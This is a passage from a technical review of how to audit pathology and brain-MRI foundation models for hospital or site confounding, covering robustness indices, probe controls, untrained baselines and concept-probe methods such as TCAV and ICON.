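*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended this work into a public benchmark, PathoROB, with four datasets covering 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. The team tested 20 foundation models on it, and the version published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026 reports robustness deficits in all of them.

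The team subsampled the datasets so that centre and class are unrelated. Camelyon, a set of lymph-node tiles, has 5,100 for each combination of two centres and two classes, tumour and normal. The team trained linear probes on three of the datasets and tested them on held-out patches, with 20 repetitions each. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work, these probes identified the centre with 88% to 98% accuracy, depending on the model.

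On Camelyon, the biological class is about as easy to decode as the centre. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, classified each tile by a vote among its nearest neighbours, using embeddings from 20 pathology models. Balanced accuracy was 0.93 to 0.99 for tumour against normal and 0.91 to 1.00 for the centre. Phikon-v2 scored 0.954 for tumour, so its lymph-node embeddings encode tumour even though the clusters that Filiot and colleagues found in them were unrelated to it.

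PathoROB also uses a robustness index, with a new formula. It sorts neighbours by both labels at once and keeps two kinds:

- **SO**: same class, other centre. These neighbours are close despite coming from a different hospital.
- **OS**: other class, same centre. These are close despite having different biology.

The revised index is SO / (SO + OS), again summed over all images. It runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means the two kinds of neighbour are equally common. A neighbour that shares both class and centre no longer counts, because either could explain its closeness. In the 2025 ratio, such a neighbour appeared in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulled the result towards 1.

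The two versions cannot be converted into each other, as the earlier example shows. If 30 of the 50 neighbours share the class and 40 share the centre, at least 20 must share both.

| Neighbours sharing both | SO | OS | 2025 index | PathoROB index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 5 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 29 | 1 | 11 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

The datasets and neighbourhood sizes differ as well. PathoROB finds the k at which each model best predicts the biological class, then uses the median of those values for all models. This median is 11 on Camelyon and several times larger on the other datasets. Studies that use the 2025 formula do not always use the same k. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) sets it to 25.

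UNI2-h scored 0.93 on the 2025 index, which indicates that its embeddings reflect the medical centre slightly more than biology. The same model averages 0.757 on PathoROB, a result well in favour of biology. Its PathoROB scores vary widely, from 0.544 on Camelyon to 0.923 on Tolkach-ESCA, a collection of oesophageal tissue.

Even within PathoROB, the same score can mean different things on different datasets. With two classes and two centres, random embeddings would score 0.5. Tolkach-ESCA has six classes and three centres, so an image has five potential OS neighbours for every two potential SO neighbours, and random embeddings would score 2/7, or about 0.29.

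### A margin for each image

In July 2026, Grisi and colleagues proposed an alternative to PathoROB's index to correct three weaknesses. The index counts neighbours regardless of distance. It gives one number for a whole dataset, which can hide a group of images for which the centre dominates. It also leaves out every image that has no SO or OS neighbours among its k nearest.

The last problem is severe on Camelyon. A tile's closest neighbours nearly always share both its class and its centre, and the first SO or OS neighbour typically appears at about rank 149. With k = 11, between 10% and 46% of tiles contribute to the index, depending on the model. Two models' scores may therefore be based on largely different sets of tiles.

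The proposed measure is the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin, or CRoMa. For each image, it searches outwards until it has found the five nearest SO neighbours and the five nearest OS neighbours, then compares their average distances:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

If the SO neighbours are at an average distance of 0.2 and the OS neighbours at 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the distances are reversed, it is −0.2. A positive margin means that tissue of the same class from another hospital is closer than tissue of another class from the same hospital. Every image gets a margin as long as the dataset contains five neighbours of each kind from other slides.

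The results for five of the models on Camelyon show what this adds.

| Model | Centre accuracy | PathoROB index | Tiles contributing to index | Median margin | Tiles with margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.957 | 0.806 | 31.4% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 0.954 | 0.662 | 35.9% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 0.986 | 0.515 | 13.0% | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 0.999 | 0.108 | 9.6% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
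| Hibou-L | 1.000 | 0.013 | 12.1% | −0.44 | 99.3% |

UNI and Hibou-L both look almost completely dominated by the centre on the index, but their margins differ. For a typical tile in UNI, the two kinds of neighbour are about equally distant, whereas in Hibou-L the same-centre tiles of the wrong class are much closer. Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median, but the centre dominates for many more tiles in CONCH. In all 20 models, the worst tenth of tiles had a negative average margin.

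Using the margin instead of the index makes little difference when choosing between models. On Camelyon, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean the same order. Both were nearly the reverse of a ranking by how accurately a simple classifier could identify the centre from an image's nearest neighbours (−0.94 for the margin and −0.95 for the index). An auditor who only wants to compare models on balanced data could learn almost as much from that classifier's accuracy. The margins are more useful for finding which images are affected.

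None of these scores measures how good a model is. DINOv2-B, a network trained on everyday photographs, had a higher index on Camelyon (0.561) than 12 of the 20 pathology models, but it distinguished tumour from normal tissue less accurately than any of them.

### Raising the index by fine-tuning

Developers can fine-tune an existing model to make its embeddings less sensitive to the site. In July 2026, Filiot and colleagues reported doing this with ten pathology models. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and Phikon-v2's rose from 0.47 to 0.81. The match between Phikon-v2's lymph-node clusters and the centres fell from 0.46 to 0.01, while their match with tumour status rose from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the five centres had supplied images for the fine-tuning.

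The procedure mostly preserved class information. On a benchmark of 16 tile datasets, linear probe accuracy rose for six models and fell for four, with changes between −1.1 and +1.4 percentage points. Predictions of gene activity from tissue improved on average for nine of the ten models. As of September 2026, the preprint did not specify the training objective, so other groups cannot reproduce the procedure or tell whether the objective was contrastive.

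SPECTRA, the method presented in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* in November 2026, is explicitly contrastive. *Contrastive* training pulls the embeddings of matching images together and pushes those of other images apart. SPECTRA uses a public dataset with the same tissue layout under 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. Each training step works as follows:

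1. Choose two combinations of stain and scanner, and 900 locations in the tissue.
2. Take a tile from one combination and compare its embedding with those of all 900 tiles from the other.
3. Adjust the model so that the tile from the matching location becomes the most similar and the other 899 become less similar.

All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the model has to use the tissue to find the right match. Only small added components are trainable, and they make up less than 5% of the model's parameters.

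The average PathoROB index rose for all seven models tested, by between 0.048 (Virchow2) and 0.366 (Phikon-v2), and most ended with an index near 0.9. These gains are somewhat overstated because the developers also used the index to decide which version of each model to keep.

When nearest neighbours were used to predict biological class, balanced accuracy averaged over three of PathoROB's four datasets changed by no more than 0.005 for any model. Average AUROC on 38 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations, rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038. But on a 32-class task built from TCGA, performance fell in 20 of 21 comparisons across seven models and three kinds of classifier, by an average of 5 points.

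The drop could mean that the models lost useful biological information, or that they lost a shortcut, since hospital and cancer type are associated in TCGA. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. Testing the same classes on data in which every hospital supplied every cancer type would help.

A higher index doesn't show that the embeddings no longer encode the site either. A trained probe can still identify the centre even when the clusters no longer follow it. Similarly, Phikon-v2's original clusters didn't reflect the presence of tumour, although its nearest neighbours did. An auditor should therefore train a new site probe after fine-tuning.

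### Site scores and the concept probe

Suppose a model's embedding had only two coordinates. The first is 10 at hospital A and −10 at hospital B, and the second is 1 for tumour and −1 for normal tissue. A tile's nearest neighbours, apart from tiles identical to it, show the other tissue type from the same hospital, so the PathoROB index is 0 once the neighbourhood is large enough to include any of them. The margin, computed with the angle-based distance, is −0.98. A site probe can identify the hospital for every tile. A tumour probe with weights of 0 and 1 is also correct for every tile at both hospitals, because it uses only the second coordinate.

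In general, replacing hospital B with hospital A shifts the embedding by s and changes the output of a linear probe with weight vector w, before conversion to a probability, by w · s. This change can be zero even when s is very large, if s is perpendicular to w, and it can be considerable when s is small but points in the same direction as w. Site accuracy and the robustness index are computed without w, so they cannot show whether a given concept probe relies on the site.

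The index depends on the classes used to compute it, so a good value for one concept may not hold for another. Grisi and colleagues tested four models that produce one embedding per slide, using prostate biopsies from two centres. When the classes were benign and cancer, one model, PRISM, had a clearly positive median margin (0.26). When the classes were six grade groups, all four medians were negative, from −0.47 to −0.09. The grade-group test used a larger set of biopsies with a different composition, so the finer classes may not be the only reason for the negative medians. An auditor interested in tumour grade should still compute the index with grades as the classes.

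Ebbert and Della Corte found a case in which strong encoding of an irrelevant label, the slide a patch came from, accompanied better predictions. They tested seven models on image patches from nine prostate biopsies, each from a different patient at one institution. Patches were easiest to assign to the right slide using embeddings from HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue (90.3% accuracy, where chance is 11.1%). HistoEncoder also had the highest accuracy (59.7%) when a classifier trained on eight slides had to recognise benign tissue and cancer grades on the ninth. Accuracy was 47.2% for Virchow2, whose patch embeddings had the fewest neighbours from their own slide. Nine slides are very few, and a slide's identity includes the patient's biology, so this is only a counterexample to the assumption that more encoding always means worse predictions.

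Across many models, the scores partly predict how much accuracy a probe loses when class and centre are correlated in its training data. Grisi and colleagues trained linear probes on data in which they gradually raised Cramér's V between class and centre from 0 to 1, keeping the number of images and the size of each class and centre fixed. They then tested the probes on balanced data from the same centres and measured how much of their above-chance accuracy the probes lost. Models with higher median margins lost less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets. The correlations were weaker at centres absent from training, ranging from 0.64 to 0.85. PathoROB's index predicted the loss about as well as the median margin did at the centres used in training.

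These correlations can help an auditor choose a model that is less prone to shortcuts. But each model's embeddings, and therefore its index and site accuracy, stayed the same throughout the experiment. The losses came from changes in the association between class and centre in the probe's training data. The same is true of diagnostic classifiers built on a frozen model, so an auditor cannot tell from these scores whether such a classifier will use the site. BIFOLD describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

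## Training the concept probe with controls

Suppose a concept probe has an AUROC of 0.85 on held-out patients. Something in the embeddings predicts the concept, but the score does not show where the signal came from. It has four possible sources, each with its own control:

- The probe may be flexible enough to fit almost any labels. The control is to train the same probe on random labels.
- The concept may already be easy to predict from the image. The control is to train a probe on the pixels, or on a simple summary of them, without any model.
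- The model's architecture may make the concept easy to predict before any training. The control is to run the probe on a copy of the model with random weights, the *untrained control*.
- The model may have learned to represent the concept. The evidence for this is the margin between the trained model and its untrained copy, averaged over many splits of the data.

Whichever source applies, the signal itself may still be the hospital.

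### Control tasks and what they miss

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed the random-label control for language models. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the vectors that a model called ELMo produced for each word in a sentence. For the *control task*, they gave every distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Grammar doesn't help with such labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They then defined

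selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so it mostly helped the probe memorise. Cutting it to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered real accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to regularise such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. These results are a good reason to start with linear probes.

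The subtraction assumes that the embeddings can't help with random labels, so any success on them is due to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its proposed probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. An embedding that clearly identifies a word also makes that word's random tag easy to learn.

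A control for medical images needs something that, like a word in text, recurs in both the training and the test data. An auditor could give all the tiles from a slide the same random label, then train and test on different tiles from the same slides. This would measure how well the probe memorises slides. If the auditor keeps each patient's images on one side of the split, no slide recurs and the probe's accuracy on this control falls to chance, but hospitals still recur on both sides.

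The standard control misses a site confounder. The earlier probe, which learned only which of two hospitals a tile came from, has 80% accuracy on the real labels. Shuffling the labels across all the tiles destroys every link between the data and the labels, including the real one between hospital and concept. Accuracy then falls to about 50%, for a selectivity of 30 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, treats high selectivity as a sign that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property", but here the embeddings might encode only the hospital.

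A better control for this purpose shuffles the labels *within* each hospital. Each hospital keeps its share of positive tiles, but its labels no longer depend on the tissue. A probe can still reach 80% accuracy on the shuffled labels by detecting the hospital, so the hospital-only probe now has zero selectivity. A probe with 90% accuracy on the real labels would have 10 points of selectivity, which the hospital's identity can't explain.

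*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used the same design on language models. Its probes predicted whether patching a given internal state would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the model's chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. Compared with a control in which labels were shuffled among states at the same position, the real probes' AUROCs were higher by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

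A within-site shuffle controls only for the sites that the auditor has labelled. If a hospital has two scanners and uses one of them mainly for sicker patients, a probe can still gain selectivity by detecting the scanner.

In pathology, De Jong and colleagues use the term "control task" differently, for their medical-centre probe, which has real labels and does not measure a probe's capacity.

### An untrained network and a shrunken scan

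In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) ran the untrained and raw-input controls on brain MRI. Rahbar compared three frozen models with the same architecture, SwinUNETR, a network for 3-D scans whose encoder has five stages. One was pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans from the UK Biobank, another was pretrained on CT scans, and the third had random weights. Rahbar averaged each stage's output over the whole scan, which gave a vector of 48 numbers at the first stage and 768 at the last, then trained linear probes to predict site, sex, age and autism diagnosis from these vectors.

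The scans came from ABIDE-I and ABIDE-II, two public collections for autism research. ABIDE-I supplied scans of 546 people from six sites. The main ABIDE-II comparison repeated the test at six other sites.

Guessing is right half the time for two sexes but only a sixth of the time for six sites. To make such targets roughly comparable, Rahbar corrected the scores for chance:

d = max(0, (b − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)),

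where K is the number of categories and b is the balanced accuracy, averaged over all K of them. A score of 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A balanced accuracy of 0.75 becomes 0.50 for sex and 0.70 for site. For age, the score is R², the share of the variation in age that the probe explains.

The table shows the results for ABIDE-I, averaged over 50 random splits. The last column shows the highest score for sex, age or diagnosis in any of the three models.

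| Stage | Site, brain-pretrained | Site, CT-pretrained | Site, untrained | Best clinical or demographic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.28 |

At SwinUNETR's last stage, the site score was 0.956 with no training, 0.948 after pretraining on brain scans and 0.926 after pretraining on CT. The order was the same on ABIDE-II, at 0.88, 0.87 and 0.79. High scores without training were not specific to SwinUNETR. In their deepest layers, an untrained vision transformer averaged 0.92 and an untrained 3-D ResNet averaged 0.99 over three random initialisations.

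A probe could predict the site without a network. Rahbar shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 values and trained the probes directly on those 1,728 numbers, using 331 of the people. The probes scored 0.95 for site, 0.33 for sex and 0.07 for age.

Each of the 1,728 values covers a cube nearly 14 millimetres wide, so little fine anatomy can remain. The scans still included the skull, and Rahbar had not corrected uneven brightness or aligned the heads to a template, so overall brightness and the position of the head in the frame may be enough to identify the site. The site signal might be weaker in a study that removes the skull, corrects brightness and aligns the heads, so an auditor should run this control on images prepared exactly as the model receives them.

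The site signal was already in the scans, and every network tested preserved it. Without the controls, a site score of 0.95 would suggest that pretraining had taught the model to recognise hospitals, and its developers might look for cleaner training data. Rahbar points out that the papers introducing BrainLM and Brain-JEPA, two foundation models for functional MRI, did not include an untrained copy of the model, although the BrainLM paper did compare BrainLM with classifiers trained on the model's input.

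Two models can get equal probe scores without encoding the same thing. Hewitt and Liang also probed a network with random weights that took ELMo's basic word vectors as its input. Its part-of-speech accuracy was 96.3%, almost the same as the 96.6% for ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6, compared with 31.4. The probe on the untrained network apparently relied more on recognising individual words. Similarly, site may be decodable from different features in Rahbar's trained and untrained models, so pretraining may have changed the site information even though site was decodable without it.

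### Gains that vanished over 50 splits

Rahbar also checked whether pretraining helped with the clinical and demographic targets. Three targets at five stages in two pretrained models give 30 comparisons with the untrained model. A comparison counted as a gain if the pretrained model scored at least 0.05 higher.

On a single random split of the people into training and test groups, five of the 30 comparisons showed a gain. The largest gain was for autism diagnosis at the second stage, where the brain-pretrained model scored 0.241 and the untrained model 0.084. Over 50 splits, the average difference was 0.023, but a paper based on the single split could have reported that pretraining nearly tripled the diagnostic signal.

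Only one gain over the untrained model remained in the 50-split results. The CT-pretrained model scored 0.153 for diagnosis at the second stage, compared with 0.094 for the untrained model, but the ranges across splits overlapped heavily. The untrained model was ahead by at least 0.05 in nine comparisons.

One split was so misleading partly because each split left only about 164 people for testing. If half of them had the diagnosis, a balanced accuracy near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, and the chance correction doubles this to 0.08. With 30 comparisons, some large gaps will appear by luck. Setting negative scores to zero also raises the average of a noisy score whose true value is near zero, so even the 0.094 may overstate what the untrained model encodes.

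The same caution applies when an auditor compares several models. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026) tested four pathology encoders on four tasks of recognising disease from the surrounding brain tissue. On every task, every encoder scored higher with the true labels than with any of 10,000 random permutations of them. However, none of the 48 pairwise differences between encoders was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the apparent winner's lead on each task was within the noise between folds.

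Using more splits makes an average more stable but doesn't add patients. In the site comparison, Rahbar reports p-values below 10⁻¹⁷ from 200 splits and notes that they describe variation between splits, not between pretrained models. These p-values also don't tell us whether the result would hold for new patients, because every split reuses the same people.

### Patient differences and other limits

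Each ABIDE site recruited its own participants, so the site score could partly reflect differences between participants. Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the embeddings and retrained the site probes. In the deep layers, the scores stayed at 95% to 99.8% of their original values. The untrained model's score fell the most, from 0.98 to 0.93. The score fell by 0.01 for the CT-pretrained model and by less than 0.01 for the brain-pretrained one.

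Those three characteristics therefore explain little of the site signal, but unrecorded ones could explain more. Rahbar gives the example of head movement during the scan, which can blur the image and may differ between groups of participants. Scanning the same people at several sites would settle whether differences between participants explain the signal, but ABIDE has no such scans.

The comparison of pretrained and untrained models covers only two pretrained models, both from one family, and averaging each stage over the whole scan may favour global properties such as contrast over local anatomy. When Rahbar repeated the study at a higher resolution, with 4.6 times as many voxels, the best clinical or demographic score on ABIDE-I rose only from 0.41 to 0.43. Clinical scores were higher on ABIDE-II, reaching at most 0.55, but stayed below the site scores at every stage.

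Rahbar acknowledges that the study can't show its comparison would detect a real benefit from pretraining, because all the models predicted the clinical targets weakly. The study lacks a *positive control*, a target on which pretraining is known to help. The finding about site doesn't require one, since every model predicted site well.

The clinical scores may also partly reflect site. Rahbar's training and test groups both included people from every site, and diagnosis is associated with site in these data, so some of the 0.153 for diagnosis could come from site.

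The choice of layer also affects the results. On ABIDE-I, R² for age was 0.36 to 0.43 at the third stage, depending on the model. It was only 0.02 to 0.13 at the last stage, where site scores were highest. An auditor who probed only the final layer, which people reuse most often, would have concluded that these models barely encode age.

### Baselines in pathology

Some pathology studies do report untrained baselines. In *Towards Large-Scale Training of Pathology Foundation Models*, Aben, de Jong and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on a small vision transformer with random weights and on the same architecture after training on TCGA slides. For tumour against normal lymph-node tissue, the untrained network had a balanced accuracy of 0.728 and the trained one 0.893, so the untrained network achieved more than half of the trained network's improvement over chance (0.500). For TP53 mutations,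 the untrained network scored at chance and the trained one scored 0.633.

Training evidently helps with TP53, but the network may have learned to recognize the hospital rather than the mutation's effect on tissue. The TP53 task uses TCGA slides, and Howard and colleagues found that TP53 mutations were more common at some of TCGA's breast-cancer hospitals than at others. The untrained network's score of 0.500 is some evidence against this explanation if that network also encoded the hospital, because it could then have used the same shortcut. Probing both networks for the hospital would help test this, but Aben and colleagues tested only biological labels.

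Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, compared trained networks with several simple baselines. One task was to predict the activity of 50 genes from images of tumour tissue. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured activity for the best model of each kind, and for a count of cells in the image.

| Input to the probe | Kidney | Prostate | Skin | Colon |
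|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Network trained on other kinds of image | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Network trained on tissue images | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Cell count only | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Training on tissue clearly helped, most of all in kidney cancer. In colon cancer, however, counting cells did as well as the best network trained on non-tissue images. Training helped less in another task, which tested whether networks placed functionally related genes close together based on images of cultured cells. Untrained vision transformers did about as well as most pretrained networks on this task, and even a single layer of random filters was competitive. Two large models trained on private collections of similar images did considerably better.

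Colour is the obvious raw-input baseline for stained tissue. In *Beyond Morphology*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) discarded all spatial information and trained classifiers on summaries of the pixel colours. The best combinations of classifier and colour summary reached 87% balanced accuracy for normal against abnormal colon tissue and 89% for benign against malignant breast tumours at 100× magnification. They reached only 38% for distinguishing four malignant breast subtypes.

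At 200×, all 12 combinations scored between 30% and 39% on the two-class breast task, where guessing gives 50%. Kheiri and colleagues attribute the drop to magnification, but scores that far below chance suggest an error in the data split or the results table.

A high colour score is ambiguous on its own. Malignant nuclei often contain more DNA and take up more haematoxylin, so a colour difference can be biological, but it can also come from one laboratory's staining if that laboratory supplied most of the malignant slides. Kheiri and colleagues describe both possibilities but did not test whether the site could be identified from the colours.

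*What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (Ndubuisi, 2026) used embeddings from 11 encoders to predict the activity of four groups of genes in 285 breast-cancer patients from TCGA. All 44 encoder and gene-group combinations beat 10,000 random permutations of the patients' scores. Ndubuisi regards this as weak evidence because almost any method does better on real data than on scrambled data. The study therefore also compared the best encoder, UNI2, with simpler predictors on the same patients and folds.

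| Predictor | Immune genes | Basal genes |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2 embedding | 0.561 | 0.493 |
| 54 cell-count features | 0.518 | 0.443 |
| Proportions of tissue types | 0.082 | 0.469 |
| Scanner resolution and slide quality | −0.003 | 0.211 |

The values are rank correlations with measured gene activity. For basal genes, which are typical of one subtype of breast cancer, the embedding did not do detectably better than the proportions of tumour, connective tissue and other tissue types on the slide. For immune genes it did much better, and the technical measurements were useless. Ndubuisi concludes that the immune result is not a scanner effect.

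That conclusion is too strong for an audit of site confounding. The technical measurements covered resolution, tissue area, artefacts, focus and pen marks, but not stain or hospital. In Howard's simulation, a slight colour shift was enough to identify a site perfectly. The folds separated patients but not hospitals, and Ndubuisi lists the contributing institution among the uncontrolled factors.

Rahbar's main result may not hold for pathology. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) describes two encoders with the same architecture and training data, one trained without labels and the other trained to recognise cancer types. The institution was easier to predict from the encoder trained without labels. How a network is trained can therefore change how much site information its embeddings retain, even though a strong site signal appeared without any training in Rahbar's MRI comparison.

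### Reading the three scores together

An auditor with scores from the trained model, its untrained copy and the raw input can compare them as follows. "High" and "low" should mean that the scores differ by more than the variation between splits.

| Trained | Untrained | Raw input | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The label was already easy to predict from the image |
| High | High | Low | The architecture exposes the information, or the raw-input summary lost it |
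| High | Low | High | Training preserved information that random layers discard |
| High | Low | Low | Training made the information easier to decode |
| Low | Low | High | The model or the averaging step discarded the information |
| Low | Low | Low | The label is hard to predict, or the data are too few |

For site in the structural MRI scans, all three scores are high. Age in the same scans fits the second row, with an R² of around 0.4 at the third stage of every model, trained or not, but 0.07 from the shrunken image. A low raw-input score is less informative than a high one because shrinking may have removed the detail that the networks used. A finer image or a set of hand-made measurements would be a fairer test.

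The third row shows why an untrained control isn't enough. Rahbar also probed functional MRI, using the correlations in activity between pairs of brain regions. These raw correlations predicted age with an R² of 0.507, but after two or more random layers, the average R² was 0.00. A pretrained model with an R² of 0.40 would far outperform that untrained network but still predict age less accurately than the raw correlations.

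If all the scores are low, the auditor should try a label known to be decodable, such as tumour against normal tissue. If that score is also low, the probe or the data probably has a problem.

The fourth row is the best evidence that a model has learned something, but it is also the most likely to be mistaken for proof that the model has learned the *concept*. Training can also make a subtle site signature easier to decode. If the concept is more common at some hospitals, the trained model's probe will then beat both controls by detecting the hospital. Shuffling the labels within each hospital and retraining the probe would reveal this, because the probe would score nearly as high on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

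## Separating correlated concepts from shortcuts the model uses

Shuffling labels within each hospital controls for one confounder at a time, but real audit datasets contain several, which are often correlated. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the study protocol for a system that grades prostate biopsies, describes a typical case. Its cohorts used different scanners, and they have different mixes of tumour grades because each sampled patients differently. Hospital, scanner and grade are therefore all correlated. If an auditor trains a separate probe for each, all three may score well even if the model relies on only one.

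### Omitted-variable bias

Statisticians call this problem *omitted-variable bias*. When an analysis leaves out a variable, its effect shows up as an effect of whatever it is correlated with. In the earlier calculation, leaving out the hospital added 60% of its shift to the concept's own, giving the contaminated direction c + 0.6 s. An analysis that includes both the concept and the hospital can estimate their effects separately if each hospital has tiles with and without the concept.

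A probe can rely on signals of the hospital even when the concept's own features classify every example correctly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution on perfectly separable data if trained for long enough.

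Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding encodes the concept and the second encodes the hospital. Some positive tiles are at (1, 1) and others at (3, −1), while the negative tiles are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone classifies every tile correctly with a margin of 1. Weighting both coordinates equally also classifies every tile correctly, but increases the margin to 1.41. A probe that maximizes the margin therefore gives the hospital as much weight as the concept, although this doesn't improve its accuracy.

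Accuracy can't reveal such a difference. Klein (2026) gives the simplest case in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be 1 if the concept is present and N be 1 if the confounder is present. The scores T and T + 0.5N both rank every positive above every negative, so both have an AUROC of 1, but only the second changes when the confounder changes.

Klein measured this in language models, where it is easy to edit one property of a text without changing the rest. In one test, probes distinguished biographies of surgeons from those of nurses after training on data in which gender strongly predicted occupation. For one model, 65 probes were statistically equivalent in AUROC, but changing only the person's gender moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores.

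Most of the probes' sensitivity to unrelated concepts came from correlations in their training data. For example, probes for negative product reviews became sensitive to first-person writing when Klein selected training reviews in which the two went together. Training on uncorrelated data removed most of the effect in three of the four settings. In the fourth, some sensitivity remained between opinions about food and opinions about service in restaurant reviews, which had similar directions in the model's activations. In a medical audit, balancing the training data across hospitals may therefore not be enough if the concept and the site have similar directions in the embedding.

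Klein's easiest remedy needs no edited inputs. The auditor chooses the candidate probe that best ranks examples in which the concept and the confounder disagree. With hospitals A and B, these are the positives from B and the negatives from A, which the hospital-only probe ranked wrongly. In Klein's tests, this rule reduced sensitivity to the confounder wherever the usual choice of probe was sensitive to it, and lowered average AUROC by at most 0.012. Ranking these examples is only a stress test, since a probe that simply scored every image from B above every image from A would get a perfect score.

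### Concepts that the task does not need

Even an accurate, uncontaminated probe does not show that the model uses the concept. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this by training networks on a task in which a property could not help. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one experiment, the researchers kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so the networks could not use tense to choose an answer. They trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs.

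The researchers then probed all the networks for tense, using a separate set of sentences. In one design, the probe scored 82.8% when tense had been constant in training and 82.9% when it had varied. They repeated the comparison for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. Across four designs and three properties, the two scores never differed by more than 2.7 percentage points.

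Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the same design started with random vectors instead, its tense score on the full training data fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That was still above the 50% expected from guessing, and the score was still about the same whether or not tense had varied.

In a final experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the *c* well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less information about the *c*.

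The medical equivalent is a tumour classifier trained only on images from one hospital. It cannot have learned an association between hospital and diagnosis, but if it is given images from several hospitals, a probe may still identify from its activations which hospital each image came from. Rahbar's untrained networks are a more extreme case because they had learned nothing.

### A high score for an unused colour

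Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) is meant to measure whether a model uses a concept, as well as whether the concept can be decoded from its activations. It calculates how the model's output for a class would change if an image's activations moved slightly along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of that class's images for which the output would rise. A direction that the model does not use should score no differently from a random one. But if the CAV is c + 0.6 s, a model that uses only the hospital will also respond to it.

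Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Explaining Explainability* with artificial images of coloured, patterned shapes. They trained one network on images in which every red shape was a triangle, but triangles could also be other colours. The red CAV had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles" in that network, even though the class does not depend on colour. The score was not high in a network trained on images where colour and shape were unrelated.

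Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the first network probably did not use red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles. That result shows only that the network didn't need red. It could still have used red as additional evidence for a triangle, since red did indicate a triangle in those images. Images with red squares would have been a better test of whether the network used red.

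They also found that neighbouring layers could give contradictory TCAV scores for the same concept and class, even when the concept was easy to decode from both. In a network trained to recognise melanoma, CAVs for clinical features such as irregular streaks had accuracies of 60% to 75%, compared with 80% to 90% for rulers and dark image corners, which are possible confounders. An auditor who keeps only the most accurate CAVs may therefore keep mainly those for confounders.

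### How ICON divides a layer's variance

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, propose analysing all the concepts together. Their method, short for Independent Canonical Concepts, estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the others and the outcome that the model predicts. It takes two tables with one row per image. H contains the activations, and C′ contains every labelled concept plus the outcome. After putting all columns on the same scale, the method works as follows:

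1. Find a weighted combination of activations, Hu, and a weighted combination of concepts, C′v, with the largest possible covariance. The weight vectors u and v both have length 1. This technique is called partial least squares.
2. Subtract from each table what its combination accounts for, then look for the next pair. Stop when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the original tables. The resulting components are uncorrelated with each other, so no variance counts twice.
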